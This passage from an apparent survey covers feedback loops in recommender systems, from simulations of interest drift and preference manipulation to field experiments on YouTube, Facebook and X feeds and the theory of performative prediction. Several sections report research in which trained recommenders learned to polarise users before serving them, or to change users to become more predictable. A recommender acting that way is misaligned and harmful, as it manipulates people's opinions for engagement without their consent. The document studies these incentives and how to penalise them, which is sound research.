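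The second irregularity is an *interest restart*. With probability *q* at each step, the user loses some or all of their accumulated interest, perhaps because they have satisfied it or found something else to do. This does limit the loop, even with a fixed pool of items. A restart removes more when interest is higher, while a click always adds about the same amount. Above some level, interest therefore falls on average, and the second theorem no longer applies.

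The limit may still be high. For complete restarts, Khritankov and Pilkevich's bound on average interest is the average step size, 0.005 in their simulations, multiplied by (1/q − 1). If a restart happens once in 100 steps (q = 0.01), the bound is about 0.5, which corresponds to a click probability of 62 percent. If it happens once in 1,000 steps (q = 0.001), the bound is about 5, or 99 percent. Whether forgetting protects people in practice depends on how often it happens, which they did not estimate from real behaviour. They also drew δ only from positive values, so restarts are the only way their users can tire of something they click on.

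### Can a recommender gain by changing its users?

In these models, changes in users' interests are a side effect of showing them popular or promising items. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether training might favour a system because it changes its users. A news service judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions, but also if its users become easier to predict or the unpredictable ones leave.

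Both of the latter are *self-caused drift*, in which a system's outputs change the data it receives. Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. Such drift can be desirable. For example, a collision-warning system is meant to prevent collisions, and preventing them changes the data it receives.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three easily confused properties of an incentive. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the training method would find that behaviour, given enough capacity and experience. It is *pursued* if the trained system actually behaves that way. A change in the training method can reveal an incentive that had been present for years without consequences, even if the goal stays the same.

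They demonstrated this with a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. The learners were *myopic*, meaning that their training rewarded only the current round, so they should always have defected, and ordinary ones almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Copies that usually cooperated tended to have better scores at each selection, so their behaviour spread. Another myopic method, which used no such selection, also eventually produced cooperation 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. Rewarding only immediate results therefore does not guarantee that a system will ignore its later effects.

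Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article raised the user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if the top article suited them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions more accurate than ordinary training did, and it changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 percent, and less when accuracy was low.

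They tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that a learner could not benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the game but failed for the recommender.

### Polarising users first and satisfying them later

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) object that Krueger and colleagues did not use the learning methods found in current recommenders. Kasirzadeh and Evans studied reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise its total reward over a series of actions. The system can therefore learn to choose actions that bring fewer clicks now but more later.

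*User tampering* occurs when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy to maximise engagement. Tampering is *learnable* if recommendations can affect a user's preferences and some of these effects would increase the expected reward. A system *exploits* tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

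In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender chooses 30 articles for a user, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

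The trained recommender usually began by finding out which side a user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks but polarised the user, and spent the second half of the session on articles from the user's own side. For a strong left user, each right-wing article shown at the start loses 0.3 clicks on average, while each left-wing article shown later can gain up to 0.35. The recommender used this strategy on partisan users, including types that were absent from its training, but not on centrist users, whom it could not polarise.

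A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards. It chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy when a less harmful one would have done about as well. The similar rewards also mean that manipulation gained very little, even in a world designed to make it possible.

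### Penalising shifts in preferences

A designer could in principle reward a recommender according to the preferences users had at the start, so that the system gains nothing by changing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that such a system would serve people badly if they developed a new interest on their own. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tries to allow for this by adding a second standard, the preferences users would have developed with a random recommender.

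Carroll and colleagues simulated users who choose less randomly when their preferences are in certain regions. A recommender can get more engagement from these more predictable users. The researchers compared a myopic recommender with two that used reinforcement learning, one of which also received rewards for satisfying both standards. The table gives the engagement the chosen items would produce under each set of preferences.

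| Recommender | Users' current preferences | Their initial preferences | Preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with both standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but it did so by shifting users toward choosing items they would not have valued before. The myopic recommender shifted them the same way, but less far. Adding the two standards largely prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting drop in engagement slight, but it was about 30 percent, which a company might well not accept.

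Calculating these figures requires knowing exactly how users' preferences change. Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer this from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. When they used that model instead of the true rules, the scores changed somewhat, but the penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. With real users, nobody could check the inferred preferences against the true ones.

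### From simulations to deployed systems

All three groups assumed in their simulations that recommendations can make users easier to serve, so the incentive was present from the start. The experiments show that some training methods produce recommenders that exploit it. Carroll and colleagues write that the degree of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured", and that they chose their set-up so that reinforcement learning would exploit the incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans caution that their simulation reveals little about how tampering would appear in a real service.

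A real recommender would also find it harder to learn to change its users' tastes. The one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation trained on five kinds of user, its polarising effect was reliable, and the reward arrived within 30 articles. On a real platform, one recommendation probably has only a small effect on a person's tastes, and that effect may take weeks to appear and is mixed with the effects of everything else in the person's life.

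Companies including YouTube and Meta have nevertheless used reinforcement learning for recommendations, and Carroll and colleagues cite reports of significant gains in performance. We can't tell from those gains whether the systems got better at finding what people liked or changed what people liked, since either would raise engagement. The experiment by Luo and colleagues is similarly ambiguous, because the boosted celebrity videos may have uncovered existing interests or created new ones. The experiment is also no evidence that a recommender had learned to change its users, because the platform decided on the boost.

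## What studies of real recommenders found

Researchers outside a platform can rarely inspect the data its recommender trains on, but they can record what it shows people, what people choose and what people think. Most evidence about filter bubbles is therefore about users, and it only indirectly shows whether the data the recommender learns from has narrowed.

### The variety of what people see

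To tell whether a feed has narrowed, researchers need to measure how different its items are. In *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (2014), a study of the film-rating site MovieLens, Nguyen and colleagues did this using tags such as "futuristic" or "humorous", each scored for how well it describes a film. The more similar two films' scores are, the smaller the distance between them, and the diversity of a set of films is the average distance across all pairs.

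Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) applied this measure in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, using a simulation that started with 94,157 real ratings from 1,000 MovieLens users. In each round, the recommender suggested 100 films to each simulated user, the user watched them all, and the recommender retrained. Average diversity fell about 7 percent within ten rounds, from 6.75 to 6.30. Noordeh and colleagues also looked for ratings that a single user could enter to get more varied recommendations, but none of their methods made a significant difference.

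The simulated users gave every film the rating the recommender had predicted, so no new rating could contradict the model. MovieLens users in the sample averaged 94 real ratings each, and after ten rounds a typical simulated user's predicted ratings would outnumber the real ones by more than ten to one. The result therefore shows what happens when the feedback loop is nearly closed, whereas real users skip some films, dislike others and hear about many from friends.

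Bakshy and colleagues (2015) studied the feeds of 10.1 million American Facebook users and tried to separate the effect of ranking from that of users' choices. Ranking reduced people's exposure to content from the other political side by about 15 percent at most, less than their own choices about what to click did. But the two effects are hard to separate, because Facebook's ranking depends partly on what people clicked before, and people can only click on posts that the ranking has shown them.

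An experiment avoids this problem by changing the ranking for a random group of people. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a research institute at George Washington University, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. So the ordinary ranking had been showing people less political content, which is a kind of narrowing, but also less content from untrustworthy sources.

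Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment without the platform's cooperation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either its algorithmic or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts each feed would have shown them.

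| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative share of political posts, Democrats' feeds | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Conservative share of political posts, Republicans' and Independents' feeds | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

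The algorithmic feed showed a less varied mix of account types. Official and other accounts supplied the remaining tenth of posts in both feeds. Given these shares, the chance that two posts drawn at random from the whole collection came from the same type of account was 30 percent for the chronological feed and 36 percent for the algorithmic one. The difference in likes also suggests that the algorithm concentrated attention on popular posts, though the newest posts have had less time to collect likes, and some likes result from the algorithm's own promotion.

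However, the algorithm made Democrats' feeds more politically mixed. Conservative posts were a small share of what Democrats saw under either setting, but that share was almost twice as large with the algorithm on. Researchers would therefore conclude that X's algorithm weakened Democrats' filter bubbles if they measured only partisan balance, but that it narrowed what people saw if they measured only the types of account.

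### What people watch and click

Counting clicks on recommendations does not measure how much a recommender changed what people consumed. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer who is looking for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Earlier estimates based on such clicks attributed roughly 10 to 30 percent of a site's activity to recommenders, but the true effect may be much smaller. Click counts can also underestimate the effect, because someone who searches for a band may have first heard it through a recommendation.

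In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared what YouTube users watched with what they would have watched by following recommendations blindly. They chose 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. The sample included many more heavy viewers of far-right videos than a random one would.

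For each history, four automated accounts, or bots, watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed simple rules. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right viewing. In the researchers' regression, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003 for the bot that took the top sidebar video. Thirty such videos would widen it by 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation of the partisanship scores. Hosseinmardi and colleagues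 conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect.

The researchers call the gap between the person and the bot the user's preference. But the real viewers built up these histories while YouTube was recommending videos to them, in many cases probably for years, so some of what the method counts as preference may be a result of earlier recommendations. The experiment is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pushing heavy partisans further at the time, but weaker evidence about how they became heavy partisans.

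A recommender could also make viewing less partisan without making it more varied. If it sent everyone to the same few mainstream channels, heavy partisans' viewing would become more moderate, but total demand would become more concentrated. Hosseinmardi and colleagues checked whether the recommender favoured popular videos and found no consistent effect in either direction, which counts against this possibility for YouTube.

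In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied real people's choices on a website that imitated YouTube. Participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. A balanced version of the site recommended two videos from each side, while a slanted version recommended three from the side of the video the participant had just watched and one from the other.

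Liberals and conservatives each started with a video from their own side. Averaged over three experiments, the slanted version raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. If participants had chosen at random, both shares would have shifted by about 12 points in the direction of the opening video. People's choices therefore depended heavily on what the page offered, though participants in both versions also chose their own side somewhat more often than chance would predict.

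### What people believe

Opinions moved much less than choices did. Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and their experiments could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04. Slanted recommendations detectably changed opinions in only two comparisons, both in one experiment on the minimum wage. Conservatives ended up 0.03 more conservative than they would have with balanced recommendations, and moderates who began with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative.

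In a fourth experiment, with 1,032 participants, Liu and colleagues tested the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become more and more extreme. They showed some people increasingly extreme videos on the minimum wage and others videos that stayed at the same level. The increase made no detectable difference, although moderates' opinions shifted modestly towards the side whose videos they saw.

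These experiments involved almost 9,000 people, but participants spent only about 23 minutes on the site. The recommendations came from a fixed network of links that the researchers had collected from YouTube. They depended on the last video a person watched but were not personalised, and the site never learned from anyone's choices. Liu and colleagues therefore tested the effects of a filter bubble without a feedback loop.

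The Facebook and Instagram experiments lasted longer and used real feeds, but Gauthier and colleagues report that switching to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) also found no polarising effect from sources that shared a user's politics, even though these made up a significant part of what people saw. Personalised ranking only partly explained why these sources were so common.

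The experiment on X suggests one reason switching an algorithm off might do so little. Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could study a switch in each direction. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25 percent of those who switched to the algorithm said that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed. Switching to the algorithm also moved an index of all the questions on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It did not change party identification or *affective polarisation*, the dislike of the opposing party relative to one's own. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these measures.

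Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's effect persists through the accounts people follow. After the experiment, 11.7 percent of those who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who had not. People who later turned the algorithm off kept following such accounts and seeing their posts. In the small group that ran the browser extension, switching the algorithm on raised the share of posts by conservative accounts by 9 percentage points even in people's chronological feeds. If the same thing happens on Facebook, years of algorithmic recommendations have shaped the chronological feed there too, so comparing it with the ranked feed underestimates the algorithm's effect.

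The asymmetry could also have arisen because X used the algorithmic feed by default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it and might respond differently to the same posts. The researchers still found the effects after reweighting the two groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a more targeted change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 presidential campaign, they used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity in the X feeds of 1,256 people. Moving these posts up or down for ten days changed participants' feelings about the other party, which seven weeks of X's ordinary algorithm had not done. Perhaps hostile posts affect these feelings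 more than the overall political balance of a feed does.

### Why the results conflict

Some findings seem to conflict because the studies made different comparisons. Whittaker and colleagues tested YouTube with automated accounts in early 2019 and found that an account that mostly interacted with far-right material was much more likely than the others to see extreme content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that recommendations moderated far-right viewing. These findings can both be true, because a recommender can show far-right viewers more extreme videos than it shows anyone else, but fewer than those viewers would choose themselves. YouTube also changed its algorithm substantially during 2019, and nobody outside the company can rerun the old version.

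Researchers also use "bias" for a lean that affects everyone alike, which is not a filter bubble. An audit with 360 bots concluded, in the words of its title, that *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. But Liu and colleagues describe work by Brown and colleagues in which real people followed recommendations from their own accounts, and those recommendations leaned centre-right for all users. The two studies differed in who watched, how the viewers chose videos, and how the researchers scored those videos, and any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

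*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes a Republican skew in the videos that TikTok recommended to bots. To check whether the skew arose only because Republican videos were more engaging, the researchers estimated what TikTok would have recommended if it had relied only on measures such as views, likes, comments and follower counts. This is a sensible check, but views and likes depend partly on earlier recommendations, so the baseline already includes some of the recommender's influence.

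Results also depend on which kind of diversity researchers measure. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) reviewed 496 articles on digital media and politics and found several reports that social media and search engines gave people more diverse news. Studies of who connects with whom consistently found clusters of like-minded people. Someone can belong to such a cluster and still see news from many outlets.

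Researchers can make a bot repeat a viewing history exactly and change one choice at a time, but bots never get bored, and their designers may feed them more extreme videos than any real person watches. People behave realistically, but their choices and the recommendations affect each other. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, found that most of the studies it covered did not account for personalisation, so they couldn't detect a bubble that forms around one person's history. They started from a chosen video and followed its links. Only two studies had used a browser plug-in to record what YouTube recommended to real users.

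Duration matters too, though its effect is hard to predict. The experiments lasted from 23 minutes to a few months, while people use these services for years. Liu and colleagues point out that 23 minutes is long for persuasion research, where comparable experiments typically exposed people to material for 101 seconds. Small effects might accumulate over years. They might also fade as people tire of the material, as listeners did with songs they had heard many times, or as other influences outweigh the recommender's.

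A longer experiment of the same kind would still miss part of the loop, because these experiments change the feed for some people while the platform's recommender keeps learning from everyone else. If all 4,965 participants in the X experiment had left the algorithmic feed for good, the recommender would have stayed practically the same, because they were a tiny fraction of the recommender's users. The experiments measure how changing the feed affects individuals when the loop is already running, but they cannot show how the recommender would have developed without the loop.

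Larger samples do not solve this. Twitter (now X) kept nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed as a long-running control group. Huszár and colleagues (2022) compared this group with users of the ranked timeline in seven countries. In six of them, ranking amplified mainstream right-wing parties more than mainstream left-wing ones. But the control group still read posts by people who were competing for attention in the ranked feed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study, which treated the supply of videos as fixed even though creators respond to what platforms reward.

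### What the recommender learns from its users

None of these studies tested whether a recommender's own recommendations narrowed its training data. To show that, a study would need evidence that recommendations change what people do, that records of this behavior change what the system learns, and that repeated cycles remove variety the data would otherwise have contained.

There is good evidence that recommendations change what people do, including the shifts of 6 and 12 percentage points in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The evidence that what people do changes later recommendations is weaker. In an experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, nudging the recommender towards balanced news led people to consume more of it, while nudging the users had no observable effect. Recommendations affected what users watched more than what they watched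 affected later recommendations, which suggests that the feedback loop works but is stronger in one direction.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user starts watching different videos. They had bots replay the viewing histories of 44 heavy or fairly heavy viewers of far-right videos. Some bots watched 30 videos from one of these histories and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. After about 30 of the new videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of someone who had always been a centrist. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still included a few far-right videos after 90. When the bots had first watched 120 videos from the far-right viewer's history, the homepage adjusted more slowly, but the sidebar adjusted just as fast.

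This is evidence against lock-in, at least for an individual's political profile, because the recommender changed its estimate when it received new data. However, the bots opened the centrist videos because another person had watched them, not because they were recommended, so the correcting evidence came from outside the loop. A real user who only picks from the videos the page recommends might never supply it. On YouTube such a user probably would, because the bots that followed recommendations blindly also drifted towards moderate videos, but this may not hold for other services or for subjects other than politics.

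On X, the algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and those follows then changed even what the chronological feed showed them. In the bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues analysed on a Chinese video platform, boosting one video per user changed the platform's recommendations for eight weeks. Both experiments show that a recommendation can change how a system later treats the person who received it. But both platforms' models had long been training on data from all their users, and neither experiment compared the platform's model with one trained on less mediated data.

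Training data can narrow while people's opinions stay the same, so the small effects on attitudes do not rule out this narrowing. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, conservatives who saw the slanted version made 12 percentage points fewer liberal choices than the other group. A recommender trained on those raw choices might have estimated that they were less interested in liberal videos, although the researchers had formed the groups at random and the two groups' opinions ended up almost the same.

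Milli and colleagues (2025) found that X's engagement-based ranking amplified posts hostile to people's political opponents, although users did not prefer these posts when asked. A recommender that treats engagement as a sign of what people want can therefore go wrong in the same way as the model in Pagan and colleagues' outcome loop, which predicted clicks well but estimated users' interest poorly.

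Evidence of narrow exposure is just as inconclusive, because a feed can be narrow without a learning system choosing its posts. In Democrats' chronological feeds on X, which showed posts from accounts they followed without algorithmic ranking, only about one political post in twenty was conservative. Earlier recommendations may have led users to follow some of those accounts, but so may friendship, work or a shared dislike of the other side.

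A platform can also collect varied data while each user's feed is narrow. Imagine a service with four equally large groups of users that shows each group a different single topic, so that one group sees only sport and another only science. Every user is in a filter bubble, yet the four topics are equally common in the log. The log has no record of how the sport group responds to science, so if the service has misjudged that group, it can't correct the mistake from its data, and a measure of overall variety won't show the gap. If the service instead showed everyone the same mix of sport and science and dropped the other two topics, each person's feed would become more varied, but the service would stop collecting data on half its topics. A study that measured only the variety of individual feeds would miss this loss and rate the second arrangement as less narrow.

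## What repeated retraining converges to

Researchers can work out mathematically where a given kind of feedback loop ends up, even though nobody can rerun a platform's history without its loop. A model retrained every night may settle on a useful result or a very narrow one, swing back and forth, or drift without limit.

### Data that depend on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a traffic forecast may lead drivers to take other roads. In the paper, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and D(θ) stands for the distribution of data that results from using that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution, but here changing the model also changes the data.

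An organisation starts with a model θ₀ and collects data from D(θ₀). It trains a new model, θ₁, to minimise average loss on those data, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. It deploys θ₁, collects data from D(θ₁), and repeats the process.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data this model produces. Retraining a stable model gives the same model back. A model is *performatively optimal* if its average loss on the data it produces is no higher than any other model's would be on the data that other model would produce. An organisation can check stability from its own records, but to check optimality it needs to know what would have happened under models it never used.

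### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the outcome is 1 with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the feature's own effect and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. The model predicts 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome.

Suppose μ is 0.1, ε is 0.2, and X is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The best fit to the data from the old model is μ + εθ, so each retraining replaces θ with 0.1 + 0.2θ. The first model in the table ignores the feature.

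| Model | θ | Forecast when X = +1 | Actual rate when X = +1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.2500 |
| After 1 retraining | 0.1 | 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| After 2 | 0.12 | 62% | 62.4% | 0.2346 |
| Stable | 0.125 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 0.167 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

If the deployed model has parameter θ, retraining on the data it produces gives a new parameter, μ + εθ. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, repeated retraining converges to the point where θ = μ + εθ, which is μ/(1 − ε), or 0.125. A model's average loss on the data it produces is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². This is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.167, so retraining does not converge to the parameter with the lowest loss.

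The optimal model overstates the chances by more than three percentage points, yet it has a lower loss than the stable model, whose forecasts are exactly right. Its exaggerated forecasts push outcomes further from even odds, which makes them easier to predict. The overstatement adds about 0.0011 to the loss, while the more predictable outcomes reduce it by about 0.0021. If the organisation retrains the optimal model, θ falls to 0.133 and then returns to 0.125.

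"Optimal" therefore means only that the organisation's predictions score as well as possible. The news service that Krueger and colleagues simulated had the same incentive, since it could score better by making its users more predictable. Simple retraining does not optimise for this gain, because each step treats the data as fixed.

### The condition for settling

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The three constants describe how the data respond to the model and how the loss behaves:

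- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how much the data change when the model changes. If the parameters of two models are a distance *d* apart, turning one model's data into the other's requires moving the data points by at most ε × *d* on average.
- β, the *smoothness*, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. A small change in the parameters or in a data point changes the slope by at most β times as much.
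- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the minimum curvature of the loss. If the loss curves sharply around the best model, a small change in the data hardly moves that model.

One retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is one half, ten retrainings bring the models at least a thousand times closer together. In the coin example the factor is ε, so the distance to 0.125 shrinks to a fifth with each retraining.

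Under this condition, the loop converges to the same result wherever it starts. In the earlier two-option example, early luck determines whether the greedy system settles on A or B. The theorem does not apply to that system because a tiny change in its estimates can switch all its choices from one option to the other.

Retraining can fail to settle if any of the theorem's assumptions is false. One of the counterexamples by Perdomo and colleagues can be illustrated with a school that helps its students if the model gives them at most an even chance of graduating. Students always graduate with help and never without it. If the model predicts failure, the school helps and the students graduate. The next model, trained on those graduates, predicts success, so the school stops helping and the next students fail. If the school always retrains on the latest year's data, the predicted chance of graduating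 alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes a study of Wisconsin public schools that found such a jump in students' chances of graduating at the cutoff below which schools intervened.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using credit records of 18,357 people. Applicants could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default without changing their actual risk. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change these features only a little, and diverged when they could change them a lot. Of the settings tested, only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition, so the theorem doesn't establish whether retraining converges in the others.

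Stable and optimal models are close together if the model's influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models' parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. But in general a stable model can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*.

### When the model's influence is strong

The convergence theorem may not cover a recommender that determines most of what people see. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that stable models still exist when εβ/γ is large but finite, but finding one is PPAD-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works. If the data can jump, as in the school example, there may be no stable model.

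Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the organisation choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower loss over all the data the mixture produces. They prove that any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, yields a stable mixture. The result holds however people respond to the predictions.

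The school can reach such a mixture by training on all past years instead of only the latest one. If it starts with a prediction of 0, its later predictions are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching one half. A forecast of one half is right on average, because half the year groups graduate. But the school still withholds help every other year, and those students fail. Stability here means that the forecasts cannot be improved, but the decisions based on them can still be bad.

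Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining finds when a model's influence is strong. In his main example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. Average watch time then has a fixed part, which reflects the video's quality, and a part equal to the prediction times a feedback strength *b*. The platform can also penalise large predictions during training, which is a form of regularisation. With a penalty of δ, retraining gives

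next prediction = (quality + *b* × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

If *b* is positive and less than 1 + δ, the predictions converge to quality / (1 + δ − *b*), so the platform ends up ranking videos by quality. A large enough penalty makes the predictions converge however strong the feedback is.

Suppose video A has a quality of 1, video B has a quality of 2, and the feedback strength is 3, but the first model greatly overrates A.

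| Retrainings | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, δ = 6 | B, δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 2.29 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 49 | 17 | 1.12 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 148 | 53 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 445 | 161 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Long run | No limit | No limit | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, the worse video, A, stays ahead of B forever because the feedback keeps amplifying the original mistake. With the penalty, the mistake fades and B overtakes A at the fourth retraining. The ranking is then correct, although in the long run people watch both videos seven times as long as predicted.

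This reassuring result assumes that the platform keeps collecting data on every kind of video and that the feedback is equally strong for all videos. The news service in the first section did not meet the first assumption, because it stopped collecting data on unpopular topics when it dropped them. To see why the second matters, suppose prominence greatly increases viewing of A, so that its *b* is 6, but has no effect on viewing of B. With the same penalty, A's prediction converges to 1 and B's to 0.29, and the platform permanently ranks A, the worse video, first. Hardt derives the formula for unequal feedback and notes that the result need not follow the quality signal.

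### Errors that shrink or spread

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, study how a model's errors (the differences between recorded outcomes and predictions) change with repeated retraining. They treat each round of training, predicting and mixing predictions back into the data as an operation that turns one distribution of errors into the next.

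According to the main theorem, the density of errors of size *x* in round *t*, for a single outcome, is at most ψₜ × |g(ψₜx)|, where g is a fixed curve with a finite area under it and ψₜ sets the width of the bound. If ψₜ grows without limit, the bound becomes narrower and taller, and the errors shrink to a single point at zero. If ψₜ falls to zero, the errors spread so widely that any fixed range contains almost none of them. Predicting which will happen in a given system requires working out how ψₜ changes.

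To test this, Veprikov and colleagues trained linear regression models on two artificial data sets, each with 2,000 records and ten features. With probability *p*, they replaced a recorded outcome with the model's prediction plus noise. The noise depended on the model's recent errors and on a setting *s*. Higher values of *s* meant people followed the predictions less closely.

| Share of outcomes replaced (*p*) | Noise setting (*s*) | What happened to the errors |
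|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Shrank towards zero |
| 10% | 0.9 | Stayed almost the same |
| 100% | 3 | Spread ever wider |

A rough calculation reproduces this pattern for the version of the experiment in which new records replace the oldest ones. Let v₀ be the variance of the errors on untouched records, and v the variance of the errors in the latest round. If the noise has variance *s* × v, the next variance is about (1 − *p*)v₀ + *psv*. The variance falls to zero in the first row of the table, settles at 99 percent of v₀ in the second, and triples every round in the third. As long as some outcomes remain untouched, the variance cannot fall below (1 − *p*)v₀, so in this version errors can shrink to a point only if closure is complete.

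Here a model's errors shrink because the outcomes move towards its predictions, so smaller errors don't suggest that the model is learning, as they normally would. Suppose buyers and sellers treat a house-price model's estimate as the right price. Houses then sell for what the model predicted, and its errors disappear. The sale records are accurate, but they no longer show what people would have paid without the model.

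In other cases only the record changes. If doctors copy a model's diagnoses into patients' files and the next model trains on those files, the measured errors also disappear, but the patients still have the same illnesses. An organisation cannot tell either case from real learning by looking at a falling error rate, so it needs a separate test for drift caused by the model itself.

Veprikov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments greatly simplify real systems, where people's willingness to follow predictions may change over time or depend on the prediction itself.

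### Models that label their successors' data

The share of replaced outcomes made a large difference in those experiments. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, calculated how much a bias can grow when models supply some of the labels for later training. In their example, some people tag their photos by hand and others let a model do it. The next model trains on all the photos and tags posted online.

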